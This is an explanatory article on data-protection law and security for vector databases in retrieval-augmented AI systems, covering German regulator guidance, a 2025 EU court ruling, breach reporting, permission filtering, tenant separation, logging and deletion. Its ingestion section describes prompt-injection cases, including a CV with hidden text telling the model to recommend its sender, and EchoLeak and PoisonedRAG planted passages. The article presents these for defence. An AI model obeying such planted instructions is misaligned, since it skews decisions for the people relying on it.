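The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. If it covers vectors, an organisation needs a legal basis for storing them, may have to delete them on request and may have to report their theft.

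Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD) has published a short guide for the state's public bodies on connecting documents to a language model, *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*. According to the guide, vectors made from personal data generally remain personal data because a similarity search can reveal something about the underlying content. Public bodies must therefore prevent both unauthorised access to the vector database and reconstruction of that content from it.

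This reasoning holds even if inversion is impossible. Suppose a vector comes from a long note about an employee's treatment for depression, and its payload contains only a staff number. Someone with the embedding model, or a good substitute for it, could embed the phrase "treatment for depression", find that vector among the closest matches and look up the staff number. They would probably learn the employee's diagnosis without recovering any of the note's text.

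In *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), the conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) requires a legal basis for embedding personal data and storing the result. People's rights to see, correct and delete their data also apply to the vector database, as far as it contains personal data. Correcting a record therefore means changing its text and recomputing its vector, because otherwise the search would still rely on the old information. The guidance does not settle whether a vector on its own is personal data, because the system it analyses stores the text beside the vector.

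A company that sends vectors to an outside host might argue that they are not personal data in the host's hands. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in September 2025, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The case concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular Español collapsed, the SRB passed comments from former shareholders and creditors to a consulting firm. The comments were pseudonymised, so only the SRB had the information needed to link each comment to its author.

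The EU Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data are not personal "in all cases and for every person", as Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains. It rejected the EU data protection supervisor's argument that such data are always personal. Whether they are personal depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the people concerned. But according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the organisation that collected the data remains bound by the law, including the duty to inform people about what happens to their data.

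The ruling was about written comments, so its application to embeddings is a matter of interpretation. Much would depend on the embedding model:

- **A commercial model that anyone can query.** Elaasar and Lopes have already recovered short texts from the vectors of such models. A host would struggle to argue that it had no realistic means of identifying anyone, though a contract that forbids inversion might make it less likely to try.
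- **A private model, with only a few thousand vectors and no matching texts.** The published translation attacks used far more vectors than that. The host would have a much better argument, provided that the payloads did not identify people anyway.

The second answer may not last. In its longer guidance of March 2026, BayLfD says that the test covers third parties' means as well as the organisation's own, and takes account of technological developments. Data that once seemed anonymous can therefore turn out to be personal. A leak of enough matching texts for an attack such as ALGEN could also make such data personal.

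Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from the model and the chance of obtaining them through queries are both insignificant. A company that trains its own embedding model on staff records may therefore hold personal data in the model as well as in the database.

Face and voice templates are a simpler case because the GDPR restricts using biometric data to identify people, which is what login templates are for.

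### Whether the theft of vectors must be reported

The GDPR, adopted in 2016, requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation must report it within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. Altering or destroying personal data without permission counts as a breach, so an intruder could cause one without copying anything.

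If readable text was stolen along with the vectors, the organisation can assess the theft as it would any other theft of documents. If only the vectors were taken, it has to estimate what the thief could learn from them. Vectors of a hundred thousand short questions to a human-resources assistant, embedded with a commercial model, could reveal many employees' health and family problems, while vectors of a product manual would reveal nothing about anyone.

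The organisation does not have to inform the people affected if it had made the data unintelligible to the thief, for example by encrypting it. Turning text into vectors is not encryption, because anyone with access to the embedding model can test guesses against a stolen vector without a key. Adding noise to the vectors is also a weak basis for this exemption, since attacks can still recover much of the content.

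A host that processes data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer may then have to decide with incomplete information whether to notify the data protection authority, as after the Qdrant Cloud break-in. The GDPR allows it to notify the authority first and supply further details later.

### Checking permissions before or after the search

Suppose a warehouse worker asks a company's assistant, "What is happening at the Leeds office?" The system gives the language model three chunks. These are the six closest in the database:

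| Rank | Chunk | Similarity | May the worker open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redundancy plan | 0.91 | No |
| 2 | Draft letter to staff | 0.88 | No |
| 3 | Legal advice on closing the office | 0.86 | No |
| 4 | New parking rules | 0.79 | Yes |
| 5 | Repairs to the roof | 0.77 | Yes |
| 6 | Fire drill on Tuesday | 0.74 | Yes |

If the system filters after the search, it fetches the first three chunks and then removes them all, so the model receives none. If it filters before the search, it compares the question only with chunks the worker may open, and the model receives the parking rules, the roof repairs and the fire drill.

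Both methods keep the confidential text away from the model, but the late filter can reveal that the text exists. When a question about parking in Leeds returns three chunks and one about redundancies there returns none, the worker can reasonably guess that the company has documents on redundancies. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports a similar concern in the 2026 list, that attackers may infer something about other customers' documents despite authentication controls.

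Fetching more chunks before filtering them helps only partly. If a worker may open a share p of all chunks, and permissions have nothing to do with subject, the chance that all k results are forbidden is

(1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1, this is 59 per cent for five results and about 0.5 per cent for fifty. In practice, permissions depend on subject, so the fifty chunks closest to a question about redundancies may all belong to the personnel department.

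In many vector databases, applying a strict filter first may slow the search or make it miss some permitted chunks. These databases find close matches quickly by moving from one vector to its neighbours, and the filter rules out most of those neighbours. An operator can avoid this by keeping a separate index for each large group of users, but then has more indexes to maintain.

A third option, instructing the model not to reveal confidential passages, is weaker than either filter.

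How current the permissions are matters as much as the order of the steps. Cyber Security News summarises OWASP's 2026 advice as "Authorize Before Retrieval", with access checks before the system generates embeddings. A check only when a document enters the database would soon be out of date, as in Microsoft's SharePoint pipeline. For its most sensitive documents, an organisation can check in the original file system that the user still has access before it passes a chunk to the model. With five chunks per question, this adds at most five checks.

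Cached answers also need access controls. If the finance director asks about Leeds and a semantic cache saves the answer, a filter on the vector database will not stop the warehouse worker from getting it. The cache has to record which documents the answer came from, or keep separate answers for people with different permissions.

Even a perfect filter does not stop an intruder using an employee's account, or an attack like EchoLeak, in which the employee was allowed to read everything the search returned.

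### Keeping tenants apart

DSK recommends separating data by tenant or function, such as department, and giving employees a role that matches the purpose of their search. Someone who works in both payroll and recruitment would have to search in the right role for each task. DSK regards this access control as an advantage of RAG over training a language model on the documents, because nobody can control which users see which facts inside a model. DSK considers RAG suitable even for health data and criminal records if the other legal requirements are met.

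A database can separate tenants by attaching a label to every record and adding a filter to every search. This is cheap, but if a programmer forgets the filter in one of twenty search functions, that function returns every tenant's records. With a separate database and key for each tenant, the same function would still return only one tenant's records.

TechTarget notes that separate databases for each application give tighter boundaries but are harder to run, which can lead to inconsistent security. The more databases a company has, the more likely it is to miss a software update on one of them. A central database is easier to monitor but concentrates valuable data in one place. Separate databases therefore make most sense for outside customers and a few sensitive departments, while everyone else shares a database with filters.

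### Limiting what goes into the database

DSK advises organisations to choose which documents they include in the database and to remove or anonymise personal data that the system doesn't need. This limits what an intruder can steal. A help desk, for example, may need to know how a customer's fault was repaired, but not the customer's name.

The same applies to payloads. If the text stays in another system, under its original permissions, a thief has to attack the vectors to recover it, but every search result then requires an extra request. Payloads without text can still contain personal data. BayLfD warns that Word and PDF files regularly carry their authors' names in hidden fields. An ingestion program that copies these fields would put the names into the database even if the text mentions nobody.

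Vectors need the same confidentiality level as their source. If a company classes a redundancy plan as secret but the plan's vectors as technical data, it may let a contractor download the vectors for testing. A chunk that combines text from several documents needs the strictest of their labels. The vectors of employees' questions need their own label, because a question can be confidential even when every document in the database is public.

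DSK also asks organisations to consider whether embedding a document still serves the purpose they collected it for. Payroll staff may need a sick note to calculate someone's pay. Once the note is in a search system, a manager could ask which employees have back trouble, a use of the note that the employee did not expect.

### Controlling who can add documents

OWASP tells organisations to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, and DSK advises against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy ones. In DSK's view, web searches regularly fail to meet its requirements for outside data. The advice to restrict sources is sound for a collection of company policies, where a few people can approve every change, because it reduces the number of accounts an intruder could use to plant a document.

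The advice is much harder to follow when the system exists to read strangers' documents. An employer, for example, cannot refuse CVs from people it does not know. In OWASP's own example, a candidate submits a CV to a job application system, with white text on a white background instructing the language model to recommend them.

OWASP suggests using software that detects hidden text. This would catch the CV, but not EchoLeak's email or PoisonedRAG's planted passages, which used ordinary visible prose. A safer design treats every CV as untrusted. The system could assess each one separately, without access to other candidates' files or confidential documents, or any way to send anything outside the company. An instruction in a CV could still distort that candidate's assessment, so a person would need to check the recommendation.

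Whatever the source, the ingestion program should log which account added each document, so that the operator can remove an attacker's contributions.

### Logs, keys and deletion

The theft of embeddings can go undetected because copying a database leaves the original unchanged. FINOS's *Vector-store access-control, encryption, and audit gaps* identifies missing audit logs as another reason. Logs are also useful after a break-in. Qdrant could not tell whether intruders had read its user directory because it lacked the logs.

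A useful log records who searched, when, and which chunks the system returned. If an employee's account normally retrieves about 50 chunks a day and suddenly retrieves 20,000, someone should investigate. The log should also cover bulk exports and backups, since a thief with an administrator's key can copy every record without searching. It does not usually need the full text of each question or its vector, which would give an intruder another store of confidential information. Operators should keep the log where the database's administrators cannot change it, or an intruder with their rights could erase the evidence.

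Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one works. If a company changes its keys every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment remains valid for 45 days on average, compared with 12 hours if it changes them daily. But a thief may need only minutes, and replacing the key does not recover stolen data. Limiting what each key can do matters at least as much. A chatbot's key should allow searches in the collections it serves, but not exports, changes or access to other collections. The ingestion program needs to write, but rarely needs to delete a whole collection.

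Deletion has to reach every copy. DSK considers it straightforward in a vector database, because an operator can find and remove individual entries, whereas removing a fact from a trained language model remains largely unsolved. Deleted entries no longer appear in search results, but Chakraborttii and colleagues showed that their vectors can stay in the index file. An operator who removes a former employee's file should also rebuild the index or destroy the encryption key for the old vectors, and clear any cached answers based on the file. Backups are harder to edit, so many organisations let them expire on a fixed schedule. If they restore one, they have to repeat the deletions made since the backup date, or the employee's file will become searchable again.
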